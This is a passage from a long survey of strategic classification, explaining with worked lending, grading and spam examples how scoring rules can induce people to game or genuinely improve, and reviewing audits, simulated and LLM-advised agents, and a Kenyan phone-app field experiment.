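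The exam shouldn't count for everything, though. If students can also cheat in the exam, and an hour of cheating adds 2.5 to the exam mark, an exam-only grade rewards cheating more than study. Cheating raises either mark faster than study does, but only study raises both at once. Study therefore raises the overall grade fastest when homework has more than half the exam's weight but less than its full weight. With the exam at 60% and homework at 40%, for example, an hour of cheating in the exam adds 1.5 to the grade, slightly less than an hour of study.

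In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) analyse a general model of this kind. An agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several actions. Each action adds to one or more features at a known rate, possibly with diminishing returns, and the principal sees only the features. The principal can use any monotone rule, meaning that raising a feature never hurts the agent and there is always at least one feature the agent can gain by raising.

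Whether a rule can induce an action depends on how much effort agents need to replace that action with others. For an action *j*, let κ be the least total effort with which a mix of actions can contribute at least as much to every feature as one unit of effort on *j*. Since the mix can be *j* alone, κ is at most 1.

- If κ is below 1, no monotone rule can get agents to put any effort into *j*, because they could replace it and have effort to spare.
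- If κ equals 1, some linear rule makes it optimal to put all effort into *j*.

In the classroom, a student can replace an hour of study with 48 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying. That takes 68 minutes, which is longer than studying, so some weighting of the two marks can make students study. If cheating added 4 points an hour, the replacement would take only 50 minutes, and no grading scheme based on these two marks could make students study.

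The proof that weights exist uses linear programming duality, a standard result in optimisation. If no replacement for effort on *j* takes less effort, duality guarantees a set of feature weights under which a unit of effort on *j* raises the score at least as much as a unit on anything else. Kleinberg and Raghavan extend the argument to mixes of actions, and prove that if any monotone rule can induce a given mix, a linear one can too. The size of the effort budget and the diminishing returns affect which weights work, but not whether any do.

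This is good news for principals who already use linear scores, though they must know how each kind of effort affects each feature. Economists have long studied a similar problem, in which an employer designs a contract for a worker whose effort it can't observe. Kleinberg and Raghavan's model differs mainly in having several kinds of effort and several measurements, so different mixes of effort can produce the same features.

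The gains from studying also last. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) models an agent who faces a series of tests, moving up a level after a pass and down after a fail. Each point costs *c*⁺ to gain honestly and a smaller amount, *c*⁻, to fake. In a single test, the agent would always fake. Over a series, a share γ of any real gain remains for the next test, so the agent doesn't have to earn that share again. If the agent values a payoff in the next period at β times the same payoff now, the effective cost of an honest point is (1 − βγ)*c*⁺. If this is more than *c*⁻, no series of tests can get the agent to improve.

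For example, suppose honest effort costs three times as much as faking and β is 0.9. If agents retain 80% of what they gain, honest effort effectively costs 0.84 times as much as faking, so improvement is possible. If they retain half, it costs 1.65 times as much, and they never improve. The levels also need suitable thresholds. If a threshold is too low, the advantages of a higher level make up for lost skills, and agents fake whatever is still missing. If it is too high, they fake or give up. Huang and colleagues prove that, under further conditions, a well-designed series of levels can bring an agent to any level by honest effort alone.

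*Maximizing Welfare with Incentive-Aware Evaluation Mechanisms* (2020) studies a principal who wants to raise agents' average quality but can observe only some of the attributes that determine it. If quality is a weighted sum of attributes and agents receive a graded score, the best linear rule gives the visible attributes the same relative weights they have in true quality and ignores the rest. The principal can find this rule without data on the population. Cut-offs are harder to design because they motivate only agents who are close enough to reach them, so the best cut-off depends on agents' starting attributes.

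### Finding out which features are causal

A teacher knows that studying helps students learn and copying doesn't, but a lender may not know whether closing a credit card makes people more reliable or only makes them look more reliable. Miller and colleagues prove that, in general, a principal can't design for improvement without answering such questions.

A method that always finds a classifier that incentivises improvement, if one exists, needs causal knowledge that data from passive observation can't generally provide. This is because the method could be used to work out which way causal links run. For example, suppose skill and open-source contributions are directly linked, and agents can change only their contributions. Given data on the population and the agents' costs, the method would find a classifier that raises skill if contributing causes skill, but would find none if skill causes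 contributing. Repeating this for every directly linked pair of variables would reveal the direction of every link.

The proof assumes that no hidden factor influences several variables at once, and that agents can always improve a variable on average by changing one of its causes. It also concerns a method that works for every problem, whereas a principal with a single problem needs to know the direction of only one link that agents can act on. Miller and colleagues say that their theorem is not a hardness result, because a principal can still gain causal knowledge in the usual ways, such as experiments.

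The rule also doesn't have to use causal features directly. An exam mark doesn't cause knowledge, since changing the recorded mark wouldn't change what the student knows, but rewarding marks still encourages learning if studying is the best way to raise them. Miller and colleagues give a mathematical example in which the classifier uses only an effect of the true label. Agents improve anyway, because changing the cause and the effect together takes less effort than changing the effect alone.

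Agents who respond to a rule can supply some of the missing causal knowledge. Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2020), in *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics*, imagine a university whose past data show that two features predict success, an applicant's school grades and the make of car the parents drive to the visit day. If the two always go together, the data can't show which one matters. But if the university gives weight to cars, some applicants with poor grades will arrive in rented expensive cars and go on to do badly, so the car's weight will fall when the university refits its formula. If it gives weight to grades, pupils will work harder and really do better, so grades will keep their weight.

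In the formal model, the true label is a weighted sum of the features plus noise. Each agent spends a limited budget on the one feature that raises their score most per unit spent, and the principal periodically refits its formula to all the data so far. Bechavod and colleagues prove that the estimated weights approach the true ones for every feature that enough agents have changed. Getting agents to change every feature requires the principal to use a particular rule for choosing among formulas that fit the data equally well.

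This result is compatible with the theorem of Miller and colleagues, because the principal learns from what happens when agents change their features. One drawback is that the university admits some students for their parents' cars until it refits the formula. The method also depends on agents making real changes, since, as Bechavod and colleagues point out, the principal learns nothing about which features matter from deceit. If pupils respond to a weight on grades by cheating, higher grades no longer lead to success, and the university might wrongly conclude that schoolwork is irrelevant.

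### Choosing what to accept

Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem concerns one type of agent, but a lender faces many applicants with different starting points. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2022) considers a principal who chooses which criteria to keep from a list and accepts anyone who meets at least one of them. Each applicant takes the easiest route available, and the principal knows which routes would make each applicant actually qualified.

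Suppose opening a new card costs an applicant 1, padding a savings account with borrowed money costs 2, and taking a money-management course costs 3, but only the course makes the applicant more reliable. If the lender accepts any of the three, the applicant opens the card. If the lender stops accepting the card, the applicant pads the savings account. If the lender accepts only the course, the applicant takes it.

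The algorithm of Ahmadi and colleagues does the same for a whole population. It starts with every criterion and keeps removing any that someone would game. It never removes one it should have kept, because an applicant's easiest option on a long list is also the easiest on any shorter list that includes it, so the applicant would game it there too. The final list therefore accepts as many qualified applicants as possible without accepting any unqualified ones. With 20 criteria, a sample of about 340 applicants is enough to be 95% confident that the list comes within 5 percentage points of that optimum and wrongly accepts at most 5% of applicants.

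If the principal allows no unqualified acceptances, it has to remove the course for everyone even if only one applicant would game it. But if it tolerates a limited number, finding the best list of criteria becomes NP-hard. In a version with linear costs where the principal can invent its own criteria instead of choosing from a list, the problem is NP-hard even if the principal allows no unqualified acceptances.

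### Accuracy when only causes count

A principal who rewards only causal features ignores information that might improve its predictions. Suppose a borrower repays if their income plus any family support is at least 5. Incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and half of borrowers at every income have family support worth 2, which the lender can't see. In past data, everyone with support has a degree and nobody else does, but a degree doesn't itself help anyone repay. A loan is worth 2 to an applicant, raising their real income costs 1 per point, and a fake degree certificate costs 0.5.

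| Rule | Errors on past data | Errors after applicants respond |
|---|---|---|
| Income, plus 2 for a degree, is at least 5 | 0% | 15% |
| Income alone is at least 5 | 10% | 0% |

On past data, the income-only rule wrongly rejects borrowers with family support whose incomes are between 3 and 5. Once applicants respond to the rule, everyone in that range raises their income to 5 and can repay with or without support. When the lender also counts degrees, applicants without support whose incomes start between 1.5 and 4.5 use fake certificates, sometimes also raising their incomes slightly, and later default.

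In *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result. They call a value of the causal features ambiguous if a hidden factor decides the outcome at that value, as family support does for incomes between 3 and 5. Suppose that raising the causal features never makes the outcome worse, that the cost of a change is measured as a distance, and that everyone in the ambiguous range can bear the cost of moving up out of it. Then some classifier that uses only causal features makes no errors after agents respond.

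This classifier remains perfect if agents become more motivated. If a loan is worth 3 in the example, the income-only rule still makes no errors, while the rule that counts degrees misclassifies 20% of applicants. But if a loan is worth only 1, it isn't worthwhile for people with incomes between 3 and 4 to reach 5, and the income-only rule misclassifies 5% of applicants.

The assumptions fail if no income, however high, guarantees repayment. For outcomes that stay partly random, Góis and colleagues compare classifiers trained on past data by their cross-entropy loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. Ignoring the non-causal features raises this loss by at most the information in the hidden factor, which is no more than one bit per case for a yes-or-no factor such as family support. Using them can raise the loss without limit, because agents can change how these features relate to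 the outcome.

A loss with no upper limit can still be small in practice. If a non-causal feature is hard to fake, using it may well make predictions more accurate. The one-bit limit also requires that the hidden factor has no effect on the causal features. That is doubtful in lending, since family money can help people earn more as well as repay.

These results assume that the principal knows which features are causal. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* avoids this requirement by assuming that agents who change their features are as likely to be qualified as people who had the same features all along. It also assumes that this likelihood rises with a weighted sum of the features and that each feature takes a fixed amount of effort per point to change. Under these assumptions, the number of examples needed to learn a good linear classifier grows roughly in proportion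 to the number of features.

With one feature, the most accurate cut-off lies between the one that ignores agents' responses and the strategy-robust one, which is set as if every response were gaming. The paper proves that the strategy-robust classifier makes no more errors than the one that ignores responses, so a principal who can't estimate how much agents improve can use it.

1. Agents who climb to the ordinary cut-off stop where the chance of being qualified is one half, so accepting them is wrong half the time.
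2. Under the strategy-robust classifier, these agents stay where they started, and rejecting them there is wrong at most half the time.
3. Agents who start above the ordinary cut-off get in under either classifier. The strategy-robust one makes some of them climb further, which can only raise their chance of being qualified.

The theorem measures only errors, so it leaves out the benefit of people who would have become qualified under a lower cut-off. The paper therefore also trains a classifier that accounts for improvement. The paper compares error rates on four real datasets and a synthetic one, with both the moves and the new labels simulated.

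| Data | Ordinary training | Strategy-robust training | Training that allows for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (US census incomes) | 62.4% | 15.5% | 15.8% |
| HELOC (home-equity credit) | 38.9% | 32.5% | 22.0% |
| Law School | 5.3% | 30.1% | 4.7% |
| ACS Income (US survey incomes) | 40.6% | 19.5% | 6.4% |
| Synthetic | 36.6% | 21.1% | 6.3% |

Allowing for improvement barely reduced accuracy on the Adult data and increased it on every other dataset. On ACS Income, it also led 2,310 simulated agents to become qualified, compared with 725 under strategy-robust training. The Law School results show that strategy-robust training isn't always the safe choice in practice, though they don't contradict the theorem, which concerns the best possible classifiers rather than trained ones.

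The main weakness is the assumption about new labels, which the simulations also rely on. It implies that a family that buys 50 books and never opens them gives its child the same prospects as a family that has always owned that many.

### Whether agents gain too

When labels are fixed, a more accurate rule can impose a higher social burden. Góis and colleagues ask whether agents can gain from a principal that anticipates their responses if some of those responses are real improvements. Agents who care only about being accepted lose in their model, because fewer of them get in. But wrong acceptances can also harm the people accepted, such as borrowers who lose their homes after defaulting or students who fail their courses. For agents to gain overall, this harm must exceed

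(extra costs + value of acceptance × share who lose their place) / share who stop being wrongly accepted

In the running example with fake points, raising the cut-off from 5 to 7 leaves total costs unchanged, and the fifth of applicants who were wrongly accepted lose their places. Applicants as a group gain only if a wrong acceptance harms the applicant by more than 2, which is more than a place is worth. If a new rule instead led these people to become qualified and keep their places, at an extra cost of 1 each, applicants would gain as long as the harm was more than 1. Applicants in the model ignore this later harm when they respond to a rule, so part of their gain is protection from their own short-sightedness.

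### Audits and penalties

A rule that ignores every feature people can fake also hurts honest applicants. In the lending example, someone with a degree, family support and an income of 2 could raise it to 3 and repay, but the income-only rule rejects them. The lender could instead count degrees and check certificates. Like payments for truthful reports, such checks make lying less profitable, but they work only when someone can verify the facts.

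Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, let the principal choose an audit policy together with a linear classifier. An agent who fakes a feature to get accepted has an expected payoff of

*u* − *c* − *p*Δ

where *u* is the value of acceptance, *c* is the cost of faking and *p* is the probability of getting caught. Δ is the difference in payoff between being accepted and being caught. Since a caught agent loses the place as well as paying any penalty, Δ equals *u* plus the penalty.

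In the paper's example, acceptance is worth 1 and the penalty is 1, so Δ is 2. The agent has four ways to reach the cut-off.

| Way to reach the cut-off | Cost without audits | With 5% detection | With 40% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earn a credential | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Raise income | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Fake income | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Fake assets | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

The agent fakes assets when the detection rate is 5%, but earns the credential when it is 40%. Faking saves the agent 0.4 compared with earning the credential, which Ebrahimi and Franceschetti call a rent, so a detection rate of 20% is enough to remove the advantage. If acceptance were not worth the effort of earning the credential, audits would only make the agent give up.

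Audits let a principal who worries about losing accuracy keep using a feature that people can fake. Suppose the lender in the earlier example catches half of all fake certificates and imposes a penalty of 1. An applicant who is caught ends up 3 worse off than one whose fake succeeds, so the expected cost of faking rises from 0.5 to 2 and nobody does it. The rule that counts degrees now makes no errors, and 80% of applicants get loans and repay them, compared with 70% under the income-only rule. These figures exclude the cost of the checks.

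Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that when agents can fake several features, the classifier affects the audit problem only through the rents it creates. The principal should add checks to the feature where they would next deter the most valuable group of fakers, which may not be the feature people could exaggerate most. Tolerating some gaming may be best if deterring the last few fakers isn't worth the extra checks.

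Choosing what to check is NP-hard if different agents can fake different combinations of features and the total amount of checking is capped. Someone who can fake either income or assets stops only if the lender checks both often enough, so the lender has to decide which combinations to cover. The problem becomes easy again if the lender can pay for as many checks as it wants and aims only to deter faking.

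Audits are most useful for a predictive feature that is easy to fake and has a maximum value. Suppose the qualified half of applicants hold a certificate, the other half can fake one for 0.2, and acceptance is worth 1. The principal can't demand more than the certificate, whereas in the earlier example it could raise the cut-off from 5 to 7. Without audits, it can do no better than accepting everyone or rejecting everyone, and either way it is wrong about half the applicants.

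When Δ is 2, a detection rate of 40% deters all faking. If the audits also wrongly flag honest applicants at a tenth of that rate, 4% of qualified applicants lose their places, and the principal classifies 98% of all applicants correctly. Doubling the detection rate to 80% deters no additional faking and lowers that share to 96%.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti also simulated a varied population of agents and measured how much audits added to welfare. The gain disappeared when even large fakes escaped detection, and it shrank as faking did more to make agents truly qualified. Audits never reduced welfare in these tests, which is expected because a designer who wants to maximise welfare can always choose not to audit. The simulations can't show whether real applicants respond to the expected penalty as the formula assumes.

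In that formula, only the product of *p* and Δ matters to someone deciding whether to fake, so a 40% chance of losing 2 deters as well as a 10% chance of losing 8. A firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers the harshest penalty allowed and few checks, because checks cost money and wrongly flag some good applicants. A planner who counts that harm prefers milder penalties and more checks. If the harm grows with the square of the penalty, the planner should respond to a higher rent by checking more often while keeping the penalty the same.

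## Tests with simulated agents

The main weakness of the audit simulations, which most experiments in strategic machine learning share, is that they assume how people respond to a classifier. Researchers usually take real records, such as those of past borrowers, compute each person's response with an assumed formula, and compare how accurately different classifiers sort the altered records. Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025) note in *How Strategic Agents Respond* that existing studies rely on static data or on responses that follow preset rules.

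*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) describes a typical simulator, which Perdomo and colleagues built from credit records on the data-science site Kaggle. A bank predicts who will default, borrowers alter their features to look safer, and a single number sets how much they can alter them. Kaggle credit records were still in use in late 2026, when *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) tested a method for producing ranges that should contain the true value 90% of the time. As simulated manipulation increased, ranges based on unaltered records contained the true value much less often than that.

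Such tests show how well a method works on real features and how much accuracy is at stake if the formula is right. They can't test the formula, because it generates the agents' responses. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, point out that if costs depend only on distance, a principal who can predict responses exactly loses no accuracy to gaming. A classifier trained with the same formula that generates the test responses therefore has a large built-in advantage.

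The formula used to simulate agents can also change what a classifier learns. In *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023), simulated loan applicants replace the features they can alter with those of another record picked at random. A classifier trained on this data learns to rely less on the alterable features. Under the standard formula, an altered feature can still be informative, for example when only qualified applicants raise it to a cut-off of 7.

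For classifiers more complex than a weighted sum, the best response is hard to compute. Geary, Gao and Gouk (2025), in *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers*, found key weaknesses in existing approaches and proposed a new approximation, which reproduces the best responses in linear cases. *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2026) uses approximate responses in training and reports better accuracy after gaming, on several real datasets. If an approximation misses a move that would help the agent, the classifier will look more robust than it is. Ordinary applicants are also unlikely to find responses that researchers struggle to compute.

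### The spam test

Hardt and colleagues deal with part of this problem in their Apontador experiment by deliberately giving the principal the wrong costs. They used 7,076 posts, half of them spam, from a site where people recommend and review places. Of each post's 60 features, they kept the 15 that earlier work had found most useful for spotting spam, and rescaled them to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

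They set the costs by hand to reflect the revenue a spammer would lose by changing a post.

| Costly change | Cost per standard deviation | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Decrease | 1 | Posts about the place, its rating, email addresses, contact details, URLs, phone numbers, numeric characters |
| Increase | 1 | Followers, ratio of followers to accounts followed, two sentiment scores |
| Increase | 0.1 | Words, distinct words, capital letters, posts by the user |

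Hardt and colleagues call these values rather arbitrary. The formula also adds up all the changes before replacing a negative total with zero, so a spammer can offset the cost of removing a link by getting rid of followers, which seems unrealistic.

The baseline was a linear support vector machine (SVM), a standard method that had done well on these data but does not account for gaming. The SVM learns a weight for each feature from the posts. The 2016 algorithm instead takes its weights from the assumed costs and uses the posts only to choose a cut-off.

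In the test, the spammers' true cost of changing a post from *x* to *y* was

(1 − ε) × max{0, α · (y − x)} + ε × ‖y − x‖²

where α is the list of cost coefficients and ‖y − x‖ is the distance between the two sets of features. The algorithm knew nothing of the squared term. It also used a distorted list of coefficients, α′, which the researchers made by adding random noise to α. In the main comparison, ε was 0.1 or 0.3 and the angle between α and α′ was about 23 degrees. The researchers also varied the amount of gaming from 0.5 to 3 units, where one unit lets a spammer move a distance of one standard deviation in the direction of α.

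The SVM fell behind once spammers could game the classifier even a little, and the strategy-robust classifier kept its advantage despite the errors in its cost function. Hardt and colleagues plot accuracy on a scale from 50%, the level of guessing, to 80%, so the curves show the ranking more clearly than the size of the lead.

They then built a hybrid by mixing the SVM's weights, β, into the assumed cost coefficients:

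(1 − γ)α′ + γβ

The hybrid is the original method when γ is 0, and the SVM with its cut-off moved to allow for gaming when γ is 1, much like the move from 5 to 7 in the running example. The hybrid was more accurate over a wide range of settings. This makes sense because the SVM's weights contain information about which features distinguish spam, which the original method ignores. The hybrid is also convenient for a principal who would rather adjust an existing classifier than replace it.

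### How much a wrong cost can matter

The spam test shows that the method tolerates random errors in the costs on one dataset. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld prove that this tolerance does not hold in general. For any two different cost functions in the family they study, some population has a perfect linear classifier under each, but every classifier that is perfect under one is wrong about half the people under the other.

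In a variant of the running example, all applicants start between 4.9 and 5.1, and the principal sets a cut-off of 7 because it thinks each point costs 1. If a point really costs 1.1, applicants can add only about 1.8 points. Nobody reaches 7, so the principal wrongly rejects the qualified half. With scores spread evenly from 0 to 10, the same mistake would affect fewer than 2% of applicants. The harm from a cost error therefore depends on how many people are near the boundary, so a test on one dataset is weak evidence about another.

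Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld suggest choosing the classifier with the lowest worst-case error over all plausible costs. If the principal in the running example knows only that a point costs between 0.5 and 1, a cut-off of 8 misclassifies at most 10% of applicants, while a cut-off of 7 or 9 could misclassify 20%. This approach suits principals who can't try several rules first, such as financial regulators. It still assumes that agents respond rationally to a rule they know.

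### Three objections to the perfect agent

*Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) argues on three grounds that this assumption is a poor basis for the field.

**It predicts patterns that are often missing from real data.** Perfectly informed agents either stop exactly at the boundary or don't move, which produces a cluster at the boundary and a gap just below it, as in the running example. But US credit scores from 2003 showed no jump at 620, a common cut-off for prime-rate loans. An earlier study also found no significant jump in Yelp restaurant ratings at the points where the site rounds them to the next half star. New York exam scores did jump at pass marks, but this was because teachers adjusted them while grading.

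Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge that lenders may use different cut-offs and other information about borrowers, which weakens the credit example. But the usual fixes to the model don't remove the problem. Letting costs differ between agents changes who moves but not where they stop. If agents only approximately maximise their payoff, some overshoot the boundary, but none stop short of it. In a field experiment in Kenya, people both overshot and stopped short.

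**Its predictions about retraining are fragile.** A classifier is performatively stable if no other classifier is more accurate on the data that agents produce in response to it. Retraining reached this kind of fixed point in Frankel and Kartik's model. In the running example, the stable cut-offs are the Nash equilibria, which range from 6 to 7.

Now suppose one applicant in ten never games. At a cut-off of 5, the applicants who have climbed to exactly 5 are unqualified, so the principal raises the cut-off slightly. The gamers follow, and the principal raises it again. At about 5.95, many of the gamers at the cut-off are qualified, and the principal is also rejecting honest qualified applicants who start between 5 and 5.95. A cut-off of 5 would now produce fewer errors on the current data, so the principal returns to 5 and the cycle restarts.

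Jagadeesan and colleagues study a population in which some randomly chosen agents never game and the rest respond perfectly. They prove that no cut-off is stable in this population when the chance of being qualified rises steadily with the score. In their simulation of 100,000 agents, the cut-off swung widely under retraining even when the share who never gamed was close to zero. A principal should therefore be wary of simulations in which retraining settles only because every agent follows the same formula.

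**The perfect-agent model leads to needlessly harsh rules.** Among models in which agents never spend more than acceptance is worth and a lower cut-off never hurts anyone's chances, it leads to the highest optimal cut-off under mild further assumptions, and so to the highest social burden. If six in ten applicants in the running example never game, a cut-off of 7 misclassifies 12% of applicants and a cut-off of 5 misclassifies 8%. A principal who assumes that everyone games would choose 7, which also raises the burden on qualified applicants.

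This last objection is partly moral. Jagadeesan and colleagues argue that a principal with several plausible models shouldn't choose the one that does the most harm. That is reasonable when the evidence doesn't favour any of them, but the high burden isn't evidence that the model is false.

An alternative is the noisy response model, in which each agent responds optimally to a slightly wrong version of the classifier. The errors are random and average zero. If the cut-off is 7, one applicant might aim for 6.9 and another for 7.1. Some people therefore work to raise their scores and still fall short, while others do more than they need to. The distribution of scores becomes smooth, and stable classifiers exist even if some agents never game the classifier.

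In the running example, small errors of this kind cause about half of those who try to reach the cut-off to stop just short of it. With a cut-off of 7, the principal rejects about half of the qualified applicants who start between 5 and 7. With a cut-off of 5, it accepts about half of the unqualified applicants who start between 3 and 5. It misjudges roughly 10% of applicants at either cut-off and at any in between, so it can choose 5, which imposes no burden, without losing accuracy. In simulations by Jagadeesan and colleagues, the best cut-off and its burden both fell as the noise increased.

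A principal could estimate the amount of noise by asking a sample of people how they understand the rule. But the model assumes that people's errors cancel out on average, which may not hold if everyone learns about the rule from the same misleading source.

### Guessing a secret rule

Secrecy makes such errors more likely. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies agents who can't see the classifier and try to infer it from decisions about other people. Similarly, volunteers in Germany donated their data to a project that tried to reverse-engineer the secret SCHUFA credit score.

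The price of opacity is the classifier's error rate when agents respond to their guess of the classifier, minus its error rate when they respond to the actual classifier. If it is positive, the principal would get fewer errors by publishing the classifier. According to *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024), Ghalme and colleagues were the first to show that the price of opacity can be positive in strategic classification.

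Suppose the principal in the running example secretly uses a cut-off of 7, but applicants think it is 6.8. The guess is wrong about only the 2% of scores between 6.8 and 7. But applicants who start between 5 and 6.8 raise their scores only to 6.8, and those between 6.8 and 7 stay where they are. The principal rejects them all, so the error rate rises from zero to 20%. Guessing too high does less damage. If applicants think the cut-off is 7.2, only those between 5 and 5.2 give up, and the error rate is 2%.

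Ghalme and colleagues use the term "enlargement set" for the people who would be accepted under the published rule but rejected under the secret one. Secrecy adds an error for each qualified person in this set and corrects one for each unqualified person. It can't correct more errors than the published rule makes, so if the set's share of the population is more than twice that rule's error rate, secrecy must reduce accuracy.

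Secrecy can also help the principal, particularly one whose classifier doesn't account for gaming. If the cut-off is 5 and applicants think it is 4.8, the unqualified ones who try to game it stop short of the real cut-off, and the error rate falls from 20% to zero. Ghalme and colleagues also constructed a population for which secrecy kept helping their strategy-robust classifier even as people's guesses about it improved.

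They tested the theory on 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a US peer-to-peer lending site. The classifier used six features, such as available credit and number of credit inquiries, to predict whether Prosper had given a request one of its better risk grades. An ordinary linear classifier was 84% accurate on unaltered data. The 2016 algorithm was nearly as accurate when simulated applicants knew the rule.

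Each applicant in the secret condition instead trained an SVM on a sample of other requests and the classifier's decisions on them. The price of opacity was about 9 percentage points with small samples and still about 4 points with 4,096 examples. With small samples, secrecy also caused roughly half of the qualified applicants to be denied loans.

Prosper once had a social network, so the researchers could also let applicants learn from friends and friends of friends. One simulated user would have got a loan without changing anything. But all but one of her contacts had been refused, which gave her a distorted idea of the rule. She altered her features as a result and lost the loan. People with few connections are at a disadvantage under a secret rule even if changing their features is no harder for them than for anyone else.

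The network and the loan requests are real, but the applicants' guesses are simulated by training an SVM, which few real borrowers would do. The labels are Prosper's own risk grades rather than records of repayment. The principal also chose its classifier as if applicants could see it. It could correct for their guesses if it could predict them, but keeping the rule secret makes them harder to predict.

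### Agents with psychological biases

Even people who know the rule may misjudge what it is worth to respond. *Beyond Rational Illusion* simulates such people using prospect theory, a model of choice from behavioural economics. Its agents differ from rational ones in three ways:

- They weigh losses, including the cost of changing their features, 2.25 times as heavily as gains.
- They judge outcomes against a rough idea of their own chances, in steps such as 20% or 40%.
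- They overrate small probabilities and underrate large ones. With the default settings, the formula turns a 5% chance into about 11% and an 80% chance into about 68%.

If loss aversion alone makes a point that costs 1 feel like 2.25, applicants in the running example will add fewer than 0.9 points. A cut-off of 7 then shuts out qualified applicants who start between 5 and about 6.1, who make up 11% of all applicants. The paper calls this over-defence. In under-defence, the opposite failure, agents change more than the principal expected, for instance because they overrate a small chance of success.

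The researchers trained one logistic regression classifier to expect rational agents and another to expect biased ones, then tested both on each kind of agent. The table shows each classifier's accuracy.

| Data | Rational agents, rational training | Rational agents, bias-aware training | Biased agents, rational training | Biased agents, bias-aware training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census incomes) | 78.5% | 75.3% | 72.4% | 81.5% |
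| Credit (card defaults) | 76.1% | 77.0% | 69.5% | 82.4% |
| Diabetes | 70.3% | 71.2% | 64.7% | 74.5% |
| German (credit risk) | 74.3% | 75.2% | 68.2% | 79.4% |
| Spam (email) | 83.9% | 82.9% | 78.4% | 89.3% |
| Synthetic (payment fraud) | 81.6% | 80.4% | 73.2% | 85.2% |

Bias-aware training gained 9 to 13 percentage points against biased agents and lost at most about 3 against rational ones. When a fifth of agents were rational and the rest biased, it gained 4 to 9 points.

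These gains measure the damage from training on the wrong formula, but they don't show which formula is right. The biased test agents followed the same equations used to train the bias-aware classifier, with slightly different settings. In one run, the weight on losses was 1.8, 2 or 2.25 depending on the agent's group, compared with 2.25 in training. If all the test agents had been rational, training on the assumption of rational agents would have worked better on three of the six datasets.

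A smaller check in the paper is more informative because it uses changes that real people made in experiments on hiring and medical treatment. The bias-aware model reduced the average distance between predicted and actual changes from 0.297 to 0.148 in the hiring task and from 0.267 to 0.181 in the medical one. The researchers estimated the model's four psychological parameters from the same two datasets, so part of the improvement may come from fitting the model to the people it was tested on.

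### Advice from language models

Applicants who can't work out a best response might ask a chatbot. Xie and colleagues compared the standard best-response formula with advice from three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, in five settings with 1,000 simulated people each. The formula's agents knew the classifier and chose how much effort to put into each feature, with a penalty that grew with the square of the effort. The language models received a description of the task and a person's profile, but not the classifier. The researchers instructed them to weigh downsides against rewards and to return only the amount and direction of effort for each feature. The simulated people followed the advice exactly.

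The table shows the average increase in people's scores, which run from 0 to 1.

| Setting | Formula | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 0.273 | 0.212 | 0.160 | 0.312 |
| Personal income | 0.023 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.014 |
| Law school | 0.081 | 0.072 | 0.078 | 0.083 |
| Loans | 0.095 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| Public assistance | 0.215 | 0.219 | 0.220 | 0.179 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that the formula may be a reasonable proxy for people who take such advice. The loan results are a clear exception. People following the formula put most of their effort into taking out more real-estate loans and also lowered their monthly income, because that raised their scores under the fitted classifier. GPT-5 gave more ordinary advice: reduce debt, use less of the available credit and earn more. This barely raised scores. But when a more complex neural network defined who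 was truly qualified, GPT-5's advice improved people's qualifications by 0.092, and the formula's choices improved them by only 0.025.

Agents can also behave differently while making similar score gains. In hiring, the formula allocated nearly all effort to computer skills, while GPT-5 divided it mainly between computer skills and education. The formula also gave everyone in a setting the same plan, because the classifier was linear, whereas the language models adapted their plans to each person. These differences matter to a principal, who needs to know which features will change and for whom, as well as how far the average score will rise.

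The language models' answers are direct evidence about the advice an applicant might get, but only weak evidence about what applicants do, since people may not ask for advice, may ignore it or may be unable to follow it. Agreement between the models and the formula doesn't confirm the formula, because the prompt told the models to make the same trade-off between cost and reward that the formula assumes. Xie and colleagues leave the comparison with real people to future work. Until then, language models are most useful as another set of simulated agents, which designers can use to detect when a classifier works only against agents that follow the formula used to train it.

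## Experiments with people

Instead of simulating agents, researchers can pay people under different rules and record what they do. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) did this with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. As far as they know, nobody had previously built a strategy-robust rule from measured costs and tested it on people with a reason to game it. The *American Economic Review* published the paper in 2026.

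### An app that pays for how people use their phones

The experiment imitates digital credit, in which a lender's app records how applicants use their phones and a model turns the records into a credit score. At the time, an estimated 27% of Kenyan adults had a digital loan outstanding. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so their app, Smart Sensing, paid rewards instead. It ran in the background and logged calls, texts, app use, battery level, wifi connections and location, which gave more than 1,000 features per person.

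Every Wednesday, the app offered each participant a "challenge" that ran until the following Tuesday. There were three kinds:

- **Control.** Participants received a fixed payment whatever they did.
- **Simple.** The payment depended on one behaviour, such as 12 shillings for every incoming call. The researchers drew the behaviour and the rate at random, and some rates were negative.
- **Complex.** Participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they were a certain type of person, such as a high earner.

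A shilling was worth about one US cent, so the most anyone could earn in a week was about $10. Control weeks showed how people used their phones when it didn't affect their earnings, simple challenges measured manipulation costs, and complex challenges tested the finished rules. The researchers registered the design in advance with the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economics trials.

### From single rewards to a whole rule

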